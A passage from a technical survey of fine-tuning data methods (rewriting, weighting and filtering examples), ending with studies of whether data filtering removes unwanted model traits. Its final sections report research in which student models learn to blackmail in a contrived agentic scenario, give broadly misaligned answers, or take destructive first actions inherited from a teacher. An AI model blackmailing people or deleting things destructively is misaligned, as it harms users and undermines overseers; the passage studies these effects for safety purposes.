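| Original WizardLM | 150 | 40 | 28 |
| Instruction stage only, no acceptance test | 143 | 51 | 24 |
| Response stage only, no acceptance test | 72 | 93 | 53 |
| Both stages, no acceptance test | 68 | 97 | 53 |
| Both stages, accepted at random | 81 | 94 | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting the responses. The acceptance test added little, and a result of 68 wins to 53 losses could be due to chance.

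In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) filtered examples before rewriting them. They trained a model to write, for each web page, an instruction that the page could answer. A second model scored each pair of instruction and page from 1 to 5, and they kept only the pairs that scored 5, which made up 13.6% of the pool. Llama-2-70B-chat then rewrote each remaining page as an assistant's response, instructed to stay close to the text and try not to add facts.

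This design directly compares removing weak pairs with rewriting them. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-2 models trained on equal numbers of examples.

| Treatment of the web data | 7B student, 12,800 examples | 70B student, 51,200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered only | 71.70 | 87.42 |
| Rewritten only | 73.44 | 90.52 |
| Filtered, then rewritten | 74.38 | 91.74 |

Rewriting worked better than filtering at both sizes, and combining them worked best. Web pages are especially well suited to rewriting, because even good ones are rarely written as answers to questions.

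### Better teacher or better format?

A rewriter with more knowledge than the original author can add facts, reasoning steps and corrections as well as change the layout. To separate the effect of the added content from the effect of the layout, researchers have kept the same rewriter and varied only the rewriting task.

Fan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write step-by-step explanations for GSM8K problems without giving it a format to follow. They also tried two variations on the ReAlign layout, one that separated the text from the calculations and one that put special markers around the equations.

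| GSM8K training solutions | Average tokens | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.77 | 61.25 |
| GPT-3.5 explanations, no set format | 342 | 48.60 | 53.37 |
| ReAlign | 328 | 56.63 | 68.16 |
| ReAlign, text and calculations apart | not reported | 55.57 | 62.09 |
| ReAlign, marked equations | not reported | 57.01 | 63.61 |

The explanations came from the same model and were slightly longer than the ReAlign solutions, but they helped LLaMA much less and made Mistral worse. So neither the rewriter's strength nor the extra length can explain the whole gain. The Mistral scores are less certain, because the paper also gives 57.62 and 62.47 for training on the original and ReAlign solutions. On MATH, the explanations did about as well as ReAlign for LLaMA (7.30 against 7.14). The scoring takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it may also favour some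 layouts.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, kept GPT-4 as the writer of the training answers but varied their style. They trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 problems from either GSM8K or the algebra part of MATH, and tested it on the same kind of problem.

| Training solutions | GSM8K | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 43.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 59.7 | 30.2 |
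| GPT-4, told to work step by step | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4, adding detail to the human solution | 50.6 | 22.3 |

All the GPT-4 versions beat the human solutions, but they differed from one another by up to 9 points. Ren and colleagues attribute much of the advantage over human solutions to familiarity, because even before training, the student assigns higher probability to text written by language models than to text written by people. GRAPE, which selects the responses most probable under the student, relies on the same idea.

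In this experiment, answering directly worked better than rewriting a human draft, but Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite. They gave Llama-2-70B-chat the same 25,600 instructions with and without the web page. The student scored 90.22 on AlpacaEval when trained on the rewritten pages and 87.58 when trained on the direct answers, although the direct answers were longer. The results may differ because a web page can contain information that the rewriter lacks. GPT-4, by contrast, can solve most school mathematics problems without help, so a human solution may mainly pull it towards a less familiar style.

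Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Mind the Gap* by removing the stronger model and having the student rewrite its own training data. The student tried each mathematics problem ten times, and the method kept one of its correct solutions. If all ten attempts failed, the student read the reference solution and tried ten times to retell it in its own words. If those attempts also failed, the method kept the reference solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% of the 48,006 problems unaided and correctly retold the solutions to another 24%.

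| Training data | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.67 | 15.41 |
| Original solutions | 23.23 | 11.39 |
| Solutions rewritten by the student | 30.33 | 19.14 |

These are averages over five mathematics tests. Both students scored more than 7 points higher than with the original solutions, without help from a stronger model. Layout alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the student's solutions may use different reasoning and most of them are new answers, not rewrites. Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts separately on Qwen, using a different training loss. Qwen scored 36.61 with the original data, 38.36 with only the retold solutions, 38.83 with only the unaided ones, and 42.03 with both.

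In two pretraining studies, larger rewriters did not produce much better data, which suggests that the rewriter's knowledge is not the main benefit. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the gain over a baseline dataset was 3.3 points with a 3-billion-parameter rewriter and 3.7 with an 8-billion-parameter one. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a slightly better result with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter than with a 27-billion-parameter one. A rewriter can still be too weak. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewrites by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were of little use and sometimes did harm.

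### Errors, variety and cost

Rewriters add errors even when instructed not to. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the original web page is a one-sentence announcement that Apple has bought the music app Shazam. The rewrite is a full press release with invented quotations from the heads of both companies. The pair had passed the filter with a score of 5, but that score was based only on the original page.

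Checking after the rewrite doesn't catch everything either. In a human audit of 30 merged examples from *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data*, the question was clear in 28, but the answer was faithful to its sources in only 18, and 14 met all five criteria. A separate example combined facts about the Bolivian city of La Paz with a question about whether chives look like grass. It describes an imaginary botany conference and adds claims about ecotourism that neither source supports. The merged examples still trained better student models than the originals did, so benchmark gains are poor evidence that rewritten data is accurate.

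Rewritten responses are much easier to check when the answer is known. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) describes a procedure that checks each rewrite for consistency with the original response and keeps the original if the check fails. This suits mathematics better than open questions, which often have no single answer to check against.

Rewriting also makes responses more alike. InsTag's tagger found an average of 8.3 tags in the filtered web pages and 6.6 in their rewritten versions. That is still more than the 4.4 it found in Alpaca-GPT-4, whose responses GPT-4 wrote from scratch. ReAlign could have a stronger effect because it gives every response to a task the same layout. When Fan and colleagues skipped ReAlign's check that the layout suited the request, the average chat score fell from 6.24 to 6.17, about what it was without ReAlign.

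The rule-guided method costs about $0.005 per finished example, or roughly $270 for all 54,888. The cost per example is about 20 times the earlier estimate for grading an Alpaca example with GPT-3.5, mainly because each merged example takes several rounds of writing and checking. ReAlign needs fewer model calls, but people have to write a format for every task.

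## Can training give better examples more weight instead of dropping the rest?

Filtering either keeps or drops each example, although most scores are a matter of degree. Weighting keeps every example and lets the better ones count for more. The largest gains so far, mostly in mathematics, come from weights based on the student's own probabilities, but these weights can also stop a model from learning new facts. Less evidence supports weights based on quality scores, and they can leave the student learning from far fewer examples than the dataset contains.

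### From filtering to weighting

Give example i a weight w_i that is zero or more. The weighted SFT loss is

$$L_w = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Weighted SFT is ordinary SFT if every weight is 1. If the weights are 1 for examples above a threshold and 0 for the rest, it is SFT on a filtered set. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing bad examples as reward-weighted SFT with some weights at zero.

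The usual way to turn a score r(x, y) into a weight comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose we want a distribution of responses π that earns high scores but stays close to the distribution of the data, P_data. For each prompt, π should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, P_{\text{data}})$$

where β sets the penalty for leaving the data. Now define

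$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y P_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. To train a model to imitate π*, we would minimise its average loss on responses drawn from π*. We only have responses drawn from P_data, but we can correct for that by weighting the loss on each one by π*/P_data, which equals exp(r/β)/Z(x).

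For example, suppose three responses to one prompt are equally common in the data and have scores of 1, 2 and 3. At β = 1, the exponentials are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights in the middle row.

| β | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

A large β is close to plain SFT, and a small one is close to keeping only the best response.

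Most datasets have only one response per prompt, so developers can't estimate the normalizer Z(x) and leave it out. Without it, any constant that the reward model adds to every score for a prompt no longer cancels. For example, if a reward model scores every legal answer 2 points too low, each legal example gets about a seventh of the weight it should at β = 1.

### How many examples still count?

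A standard measure of how concentrated the weights are is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With weights of 0 and 1, this is the number of examples kept. For the three responses above, it is 2.98 at β = 10, 1.96 at β = 1 and 1.01 at β = 0.2.

Exponential weights also amplify grading errors. A score that is one point too high multiplies the weight by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.2. Suppose all the examples are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. In a large dataset of n examples, the effective sample size is then n × exp(−s²/β²). If s is 1 and there are 10,000 examples, the effective size is about 7,800 at β = 2, 3,700 at β = 1 and only 180 at β = 0.5. The student would learn mostly from the examples whose scores were raised most by chance.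 A filter limits this damage because it gives every example it keeps the same weight. Capping the weights has a similar effect.

### OpenChat: weights by source

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, scored each conversation only by its source, which avoided noisy individual scores. They used about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, roughly 6,000 from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. They derived exponential weights as above. Since every conversation from one source has the same score, there are only two weights, which they set to 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5.

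They also named the source in each conversation's template, so that the model learned two styles of answer instead of a blend. When the trained model is used, the template always names GPT-4. HelpSteer2's attribute labels work on the same principle.

They trained Llama-2-13B on the same conversations in several ways. The table shows each resulting model's win rates against older OpenAI models on three sets of requests, as judged by LLMs.

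| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Vicuna-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT, all conversations | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| Plain SFT, GPT-4 conversations only | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 67.9 |
| Weights only | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| Source labels only | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Weights and source labels | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |

(The paper prints an average of 64.5 for the second row, which doesn't match its three scores.)

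Weighting alone beat plain SFT on all the data but did worse on average than dropping the GPT-3.5 conversations. This may be because the GPT-3.5 conversations are so numerous that, even at a weight of 0.1, they make up 6,400 of a total weight of 12,400, or just over half. Weighting keeps more data than filtering does, with an effective sample size of about 23,000, but much of it is the weaker GPT-3.5 data. Source labels made a far larger difference than weights. Labels alone raised the average by 21.3 points, and adding weights to them raised it by another 3.3.

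### Importance-weighted SFT

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the relation between filtering and reinforcement learning. Let R be 1 for a response that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. A model's expected reward can be written as an average over the data, and the inequality z ≥ 1 + log z then gives a lower bound:

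$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\,R\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\bigl[R\,\log P(y\mid x)\bigr] + \text{constant}$$

SFT on filtered data maximises the right-hand side, so it raises a lower bound on the reward. The bound is exact when the model matches the data, since both sides of the inequality equal 1 at z = 1, and it loosens as the model moves away. At z = 5, for example, 1 + log z is only 2.6.

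To tighten the bound, they weight each response by q/P_data, where q is the response's probability under a recent copy of the student. A response that has become more probable during training therefore gets more weight, which raises its probability further.

The paper illustrates the effect with a machine that has two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. If the data has 50 pulls of each, 25 left pulls and 50 right pulls succeed. SFT on the successes trains the model to pull the right lever two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. With importance weights, the model favors the right lever more and more until it always pulls it.

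This depends on knowing P_data. Suppose the data instead had 90 left pulls and 10 right ones, so 45 left pulls and 10 right pulls succeed. Dividing by the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, still favours the right lever. But a developer who wrongly assumed an even split would train a model that always pulls left. In their language-model experiment, Qin and Springenberg couldn't compute P_data because they had no access to the model that wrote the responses, so they used the untrained student in that model's place.

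The weights can also become extremely large. If each token of a 10,000-token reasoning trace becomes 1% more probable, the whole trace becomes about 10⁴³ times more probable. The weights are therefore shrunk and clipped.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the updated s1 set of 1,000 reasoning traces. The model scored higher than published results for plain SFT on the same traces: 66.7% versus 56.7% on AIME 2024, 64.1% versus 60.6% on GPQA Diamond, and 94.8% versus 94.4% on MATH500. The AIME gain is three problems out of 30, so this is weak evidence.

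Their robot simulations compare filtering with weighting more directly. For three walking tasks, they kept the best 10% of recorded attempts, then either treated these equally or sampled them in proportion to a coarse quality score. When the recordings were of mixed quality, sampling by quality raised the task scores from 35.1 to 39.3, from 79.0 to 84.9 and from 58.8 to 66.2. It did not improve the scores when the recordings came from experts. Graded weights can only help if the examples that pass the filter still differ in quality.

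### Dynamic Fine-Tuning: weights for tokens

The next method needs no quality score at all. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply the loss on each token by the probability p_t that the student currently gives it:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t, \qquad p_t = P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here sg means that training treats the weight as a constant. The gradient of −log p is −(1/p)∇p, so ordinary SFT reacts most strongly to tokens that the student finds unlikely. Multiplying by p cancels the 1/p. Models compute probabilities from a raw score for each token, and SFT pushes up the correct token's raw score with a strength of 1 − p, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) does so with a strength of p(1 − p):

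| Probability of the token | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DFT thus learns most from tokens the student is unsure about and almost nothing from those it considers very unlikely.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath and averaged their accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | SFT | DFT |
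|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |

DFT also helped with code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2 on HumanEval before fine-tuning, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT. Weighting whole responses by their probability failed because that probability is so small that it almost erases the loss. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.75 with this weighting.

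The ranking was reversed on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62% and DFT lowered it to 30.14%. A student model gives low probability to correct answers it hasn't learned, so DFT barely trains on them. It discounts new facts as heavily as mistakes, and selection by loss has the same limit.

Another experiment allows a comparison with filtering. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and Wu and colleagues kept the roughly 140,000 correct answers.

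| Training data | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| The student's own correct answers | 23.97 | 35.43 |

Changing the loss alone added 13.6 points, changing the data alone added 6.0, and changing both added 17.4. The new solutions were filtered but also came from a different author, so filtering alone may account for less than 6 points.

DFT beat importance-weighted SFT on four of the five models in the main table, by 1.3 to 4.2 points, and lost by 2.5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It also seems to disturb other abilities less than SFT. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three models on TruthfulQA, which was outside their training domain. The models scored 55.70, 59.50 and 49.42 after SFT, and 60.82, 65.06 and 57.31 after DFT. Importance weighting scored 6 points below SFT on the first model and about 1 point above it on the other two. A method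 that makes smaller changes to unlikely tokens should preserve more of the original model, for the same reason that it teaches fewer new facts.

### Weighting preference pairs

Developers often run DPO on responses that other models wrote, some of which the student would almost never produce. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, give such pairs less influence by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by w(y_w)·w(y_l), where

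$$w(y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v P(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The sum over v covers every token in the vocabulary and equals the average probability the student gives to a token it samples itself. Dividing by this sum brings the weights of the student's own responses close to 1, even on prompts where the student is unsure how to continue. Averaging over the T tokens keeps long responses from getting tiny weights.

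The experiments used 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs and five random seeds. Weighting raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 20.6% with plain DPO to 24.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MT-Bench scores hardly changed. Using pairs that included the student's own responses helped much more, raising the win rates with plain DPO to 37.9% and 44.2%. Weighting then added 4.1 and 1.6 points. A developer who has the compute to sample from the student should therefore do that first.

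The weights only roughly imitate such sampling, because an exact correction would also divide by the probability of each response under the model that wrote it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) criticizes WPO as an incorrect adjustment but finds that it consistently improved on DPO.

### Dropping single tokens

Individual tokens within a response can also be given weights of 0 or 1. *ssToken* (2025) credits this idea to RHO-1, a 2024 method that selected tokens for pretraining. *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to SFT. It removes uninformative tokens from the loss, whereas T-SHIRT, described earlier, uses informative tokens to rank whole examples.

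It scores each token by how much its loss falls between a base model and a better reference model:

$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log P_{\text{reference}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses only the top k% of tokens in the dataset, so an example is dropped entirely if none of its tokens qualify. A token whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.40 scores 2.1 and is probably kept at full weight, whereas DFT would give it a weight of only 0.05. A token whose probability rises from 0.95 to 0.96 scores 0.01 and is probably dropped, since the base model already gave it a high probability.

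In the simpler version, the two models stay fixed. In the other, the developer splits the data into parts and trains on all the tokens of the first. The resulting model serves as the reference for cleaning the second part, trains on what remains, and then helps clean the third. Pang, Di and colleagues report consistent gains over their baselines. Their analysis bounds the error of training on all M tokens, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

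$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}$$

where η is the share of tokens with the wrong keep-or-drop label. Cleaning lowers η but also lowers M, so it pays only if it removes enough noise to make up for the lost data. They expect the fixed version to give stable but limited gains, and the repeated version to have more potential but to need more care, because a poor reference model can pass its errors on to the next round.

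### Can quality labels teach more than filtering does?

Filters and weights use a quality label only to decide how much an example counts. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, prove that the labels can be much more useful under strict conditions. They study n samples from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ*. A rule that also depends on θ* labels each sample good or bad without error. For example, a sample may be good if its probability density is above a known threshold.

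For example, samples might come from a bell curve with an unknown centre, where a sample is good if it lies within 1 of that centre. If the good samples run from 4.02 to 5.97, the centre must be between 4.97 and 5.02. As the number of samples n grows, the outermost good samples approach the true limits at a rate of 1/n, so this interval shrinks at the same rate. The error of an ordinary average shrinks more slowly, at a rate of 1/√n.

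The general theorem covers any estimate θ̂ that agrees with every good label. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert \;\leq\; \frac{C\,\bigl(d\log(n/d) + \log(1/\delta)\bigr)}{\alpha\, n}$$

where C is a constant. One assumption is that d, the VC dimension, is finite, which limits how complicated the boundary between good and bad can be. The other is that moving θ a small distance t away from θ* wrongly relabels at least a share αt of the samples from good to bad. Jourdan and Flammarion also prove that no method can beat the 1/n rate in general.

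Averaging only the good samples, which was the closest method to filtering in their experiments, converged at the slow rate. So did methods that add a smooth penalty for disagreeing with the labels. Good-or-bad labels were more informative than pairwise preferences in some cases and less informative in others. For example, if every sample is above the threshold, the labels are useless, but comparisons between samples can still locate θ*.

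The experiments used simple distributions with up to 10,000 samples and no language models. Under the paper's model of noisy labels, standard estimators return to the 1/√n rate. Treating an LLM grader's verdicts as hard constraints would be risky, because a single wrong label can rule out the true θ*.

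## Does filtering the data remove unwanted behaviour?

The filters described so far are meant to make a model more capable or its answers more useful. Developers also want to use filters to remove unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or compliance with dangerous requests, by finding the examples that teach it, dropping them and training again. This works when a small, recognisable group of examples causes the behaviour. Many traits have no such group, and then dropping the most suspicious examples does little more than dropping random ones.

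### Which stage shapes the behaviour?

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most safety-relevant traits of Gemini come from pretraining and SFT rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team applied only the usual SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models. Both versions of each model behaved similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a coding task where the model can cheat, and 50,000 prompts from real users. The team doesn't extend the claim to other model families and warns that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

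*Where do LLM values come from* found a different pattern in Olmo 3. It ranks 265 values by how strongly the 7-billion-parameter model's answers favour them after each training stage. The ranking shifted toward safety during SFT, shifted back during DPO, and changed little during reinforcement learning. So SFT data is the obvious place to filter for Gemini, but for Olmo 3 the DPO preference pairs matter too.

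### Rosser and Lee: removing the suspects

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested such a filter on a small version of Olmo 3's SFT. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining, the stage between pretraining and SFT, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official set. They chose seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the midtrained one: using bold and other formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They tested each behaviour with 100 questions and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

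To find the responsible examples, they used four families of training data attribution:

- An LLM grader, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored it from −5 to 5 on a rubric for the behaviour.
- A probe on the model's internal activations learned to tell responses that show the behaviour from responses that show its opposite. It then scored every example.
- Activation methods measured how SFT had shifted the model's activations on questions that bring out the behaviour, and looked for examples where the activations had shifted in the same direction.
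- EK-FAC, a gradient-based method, estimated how the behaviour would change if an example counted slightly more in training.

For each method and behaviour, Rosser and Lee removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model and compared it with one retrained after removing the same share at random. Filtering reduced refusals, but for the other behaviours no method was generally better than random removal. The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks came from a training run that had barely turned the model into an assistant.

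The result for "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combine "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern". A filter that removes 2,500 examples could have removed all of these, yet the retrained model used the phrase as much as before.

Bad attribution methods could explain these failures, so Rosser and Lee also ran an easier test. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture produces emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad advice also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples with the highest scores.

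| Method of removal | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM grader | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The LLM grader's filter eliminated the misalignment, so at least some of these methods can find a cause in one distinct dataset. But this test was far easier than the main one, because half of the training set was bad and the filter could remove half. Catching more bad examples also didn't guarantee a better result, since EK-FAC caught 191 more than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment.

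### Learned in SFT, or already there?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the main result. SFT may teach these behaviours through faint signals spread over all the data, or the model may already have learned them as part of how an assistant talks, so that SFT only has to switch it into that role.

Several experiments favour the second explanation. After training on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone, the midtrained model still began to lean liberal and present both sides. Bold formatting and validation of feelings appeared more weakly, and refusals didn't increase. In another test, the midtrained model continued responses from the official SFT model that had been cut off just before a behaviour appeared. For most behaviours, its continuations were similar to the official model's.

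Refusal and validation of feelings were the exceptions, so the model seems to have learned those two from SFT. Rosser and Lee confirmed this for refusal by adding the examples most associated with it to the coding-only set, which made the model refuse again. But filtering did not remove validation of feelings, so even a behaviour learned from SFT can be hard to filter out.

The small training run limits what we can conclude. Only 49% of the resulting model's responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 14.5% for the midtrained model and 98% for the official one. Some of the apparent change in behaviour is therefore a change in how often the model answers the question. The LLM grader also had much the same instructions for every behaviour, which were to look for deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning. Those traits may help to explain validation of feelings but have little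 to do with bold text.

Readers also objected in the comments that Olmo 3's midtraining already includes a good deal of data resembling the SFT set, so the "before" model had seen the behaviours. Rosser and Lee had anticipated this and repeated the test for two behaviours on the model from before midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better on that model, especially for validation of feelings at 10%, but they still found the effect surprisingly small.

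The other objection concerned bold text. Rosser and Lee had deleted the bold markers from their training data, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. A reader ran a quick replication with Claude's help, and the results suggested that removing the markers from the right part of the data does reduce bold text. In the replication, 69% of the starting model's answers contained bold text, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways, and the two tests may have used different questions. The result for bold text is therefore less secure than the other results.

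### Dropping prompts or replacing the responses

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda's team, changes the responses and keeps the prompts. It studies three traits of Gemini after SFT: expressing distress when a user keeps saying its answers are wrong, date confusion (doubting that the year is 2026), and blackmail in a contrived agentic scenario. The team tested date confusion with 800 requests to summarise documents from 2026.

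The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on responses to 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the student showed date confusion and blackmail. These traits largely disappeared when the student was trained on Olmo 3's original responses to the same prompts, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The scores of students trained on responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also tended to rise and fall with their teachers' scores.

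The team then looked for the prompts that mattered. In 734 of the 10,000, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date, and in 540 at least one involved roleplay. The date prompts controlled date confusion and the roleplay prompts controlled blackmail, in the following way:

| Responses to the relevant prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo 3's | yes |
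| Olmo 3's | Gemini's | no |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | yes, almost unchanged |

So 5–7% of the prompts were enough to cause or prevent the trait, depending on where the answers came from, but removing those prompts had almost no effect. A developer who tested only filtering would have wrongly concluded that they didn't matter.

The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that a student model picks up this tendency. Blackmail spread more easily than date confusion. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the two models had refused was enough to increase blackmail.

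These results are preliminary. The student trained on Olmo 3's responses was the least likely to blackmail when it noticed the opportunity, but it also noticed slightly less often, which might partly explain why it blackmailed less. Date confusion may not be specific to Google's models. One reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test and found it in Gemma models, but not much more than in Qwen.

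### What gets past the filter?

Google DeepMind lists several reasons why a trait might survive filtering, and its experiments rule out some of them for date confusion and blackmail.

Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on Olmo 3's responses largely removed both traits, so the main cause here can't be that pretraining instilled them so firmly that any SFT data brings them out. That remains a good explanation for the general assistant habits that Rosser and Lee studied.

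Both traits persisted when the prompts came from Olmo 3 and only the responses came from Gemini, which suggests that the original prompts were not the cause. But distress fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on the teacher, so something specific to Gemini's own SFT data, in the prompts or the responses to them, may be causing it.

Subliminal learning is another possible explanation. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can acquire its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. One student came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls. Misalignment could pass to a student in the same way, even through filtered data. But the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model, and Gemini 3 Flash and its teachers did not, so it is unlikely to explain the Gemini results.

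That condition may not always hold. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained agents on filtered records of safe tasks from a teacher that tended to delete things. When a task left the choice open, the students' first action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. The rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% across training seeds. Average rates also rose when the teacher was a Llama model and the student a Qwen model.

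Two explanations remain for date confusion and blackmail. The remaining data may contain mild versions of the trait that no grader flags, and the student may generalise from them. Or the student may infer what kind of assistant would write these responses and adopt that whole character, including the parts the filter removed. When the team replaced random shares of Olmo 3's responses with Gemini's, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The team read this as mild evidence for the second explanation, but many mild examples adding up would produce much the same pattern.

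### Why rewriting does more than deleting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested deletion and rewriting on the same examples. They chose the examples with influence functions, the approach that EK-FAC approximates. Let f(θ) measure the behaviour, here the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a set of responses showing it. For an example z with loss ℓ, the influence is

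$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive score predicts that giving z slightly more weight will strengthen the behaviour. This resembles the gradient products that LESS uses to select data for a capability, with H⁻¹ added to account for the shape of the loss.

Luo and colleagues studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used influence scores to select 2.5% of the SFT data for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Replacing their responses with abstentions made every model abstain more often, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models abstain less. Both changes had larger effects than the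 same rewriting of random examples. This suggests that the influence scores had found examples that mattered for abstention, although the deletion results did not show it.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the difference. Suppose an example pushes the model toward a behaviour with strength a. Deleting it reduces the total push by a, which may be a tiny share of the total in a large dataset. Replacing its response with one that pushes the other way with strength b reduces the total by a + b. The new response also shows the model what to do on that kind of prompt, whereas after deletion the model has to generalise from the rest of the data.

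The same contrast appeared for safety refusals, although Rosser and Lee did reduce refusals by filtering. They removed at least four times as large a share of the data, which may explain the difference.

### Tracing harmful compliance to preference pairs

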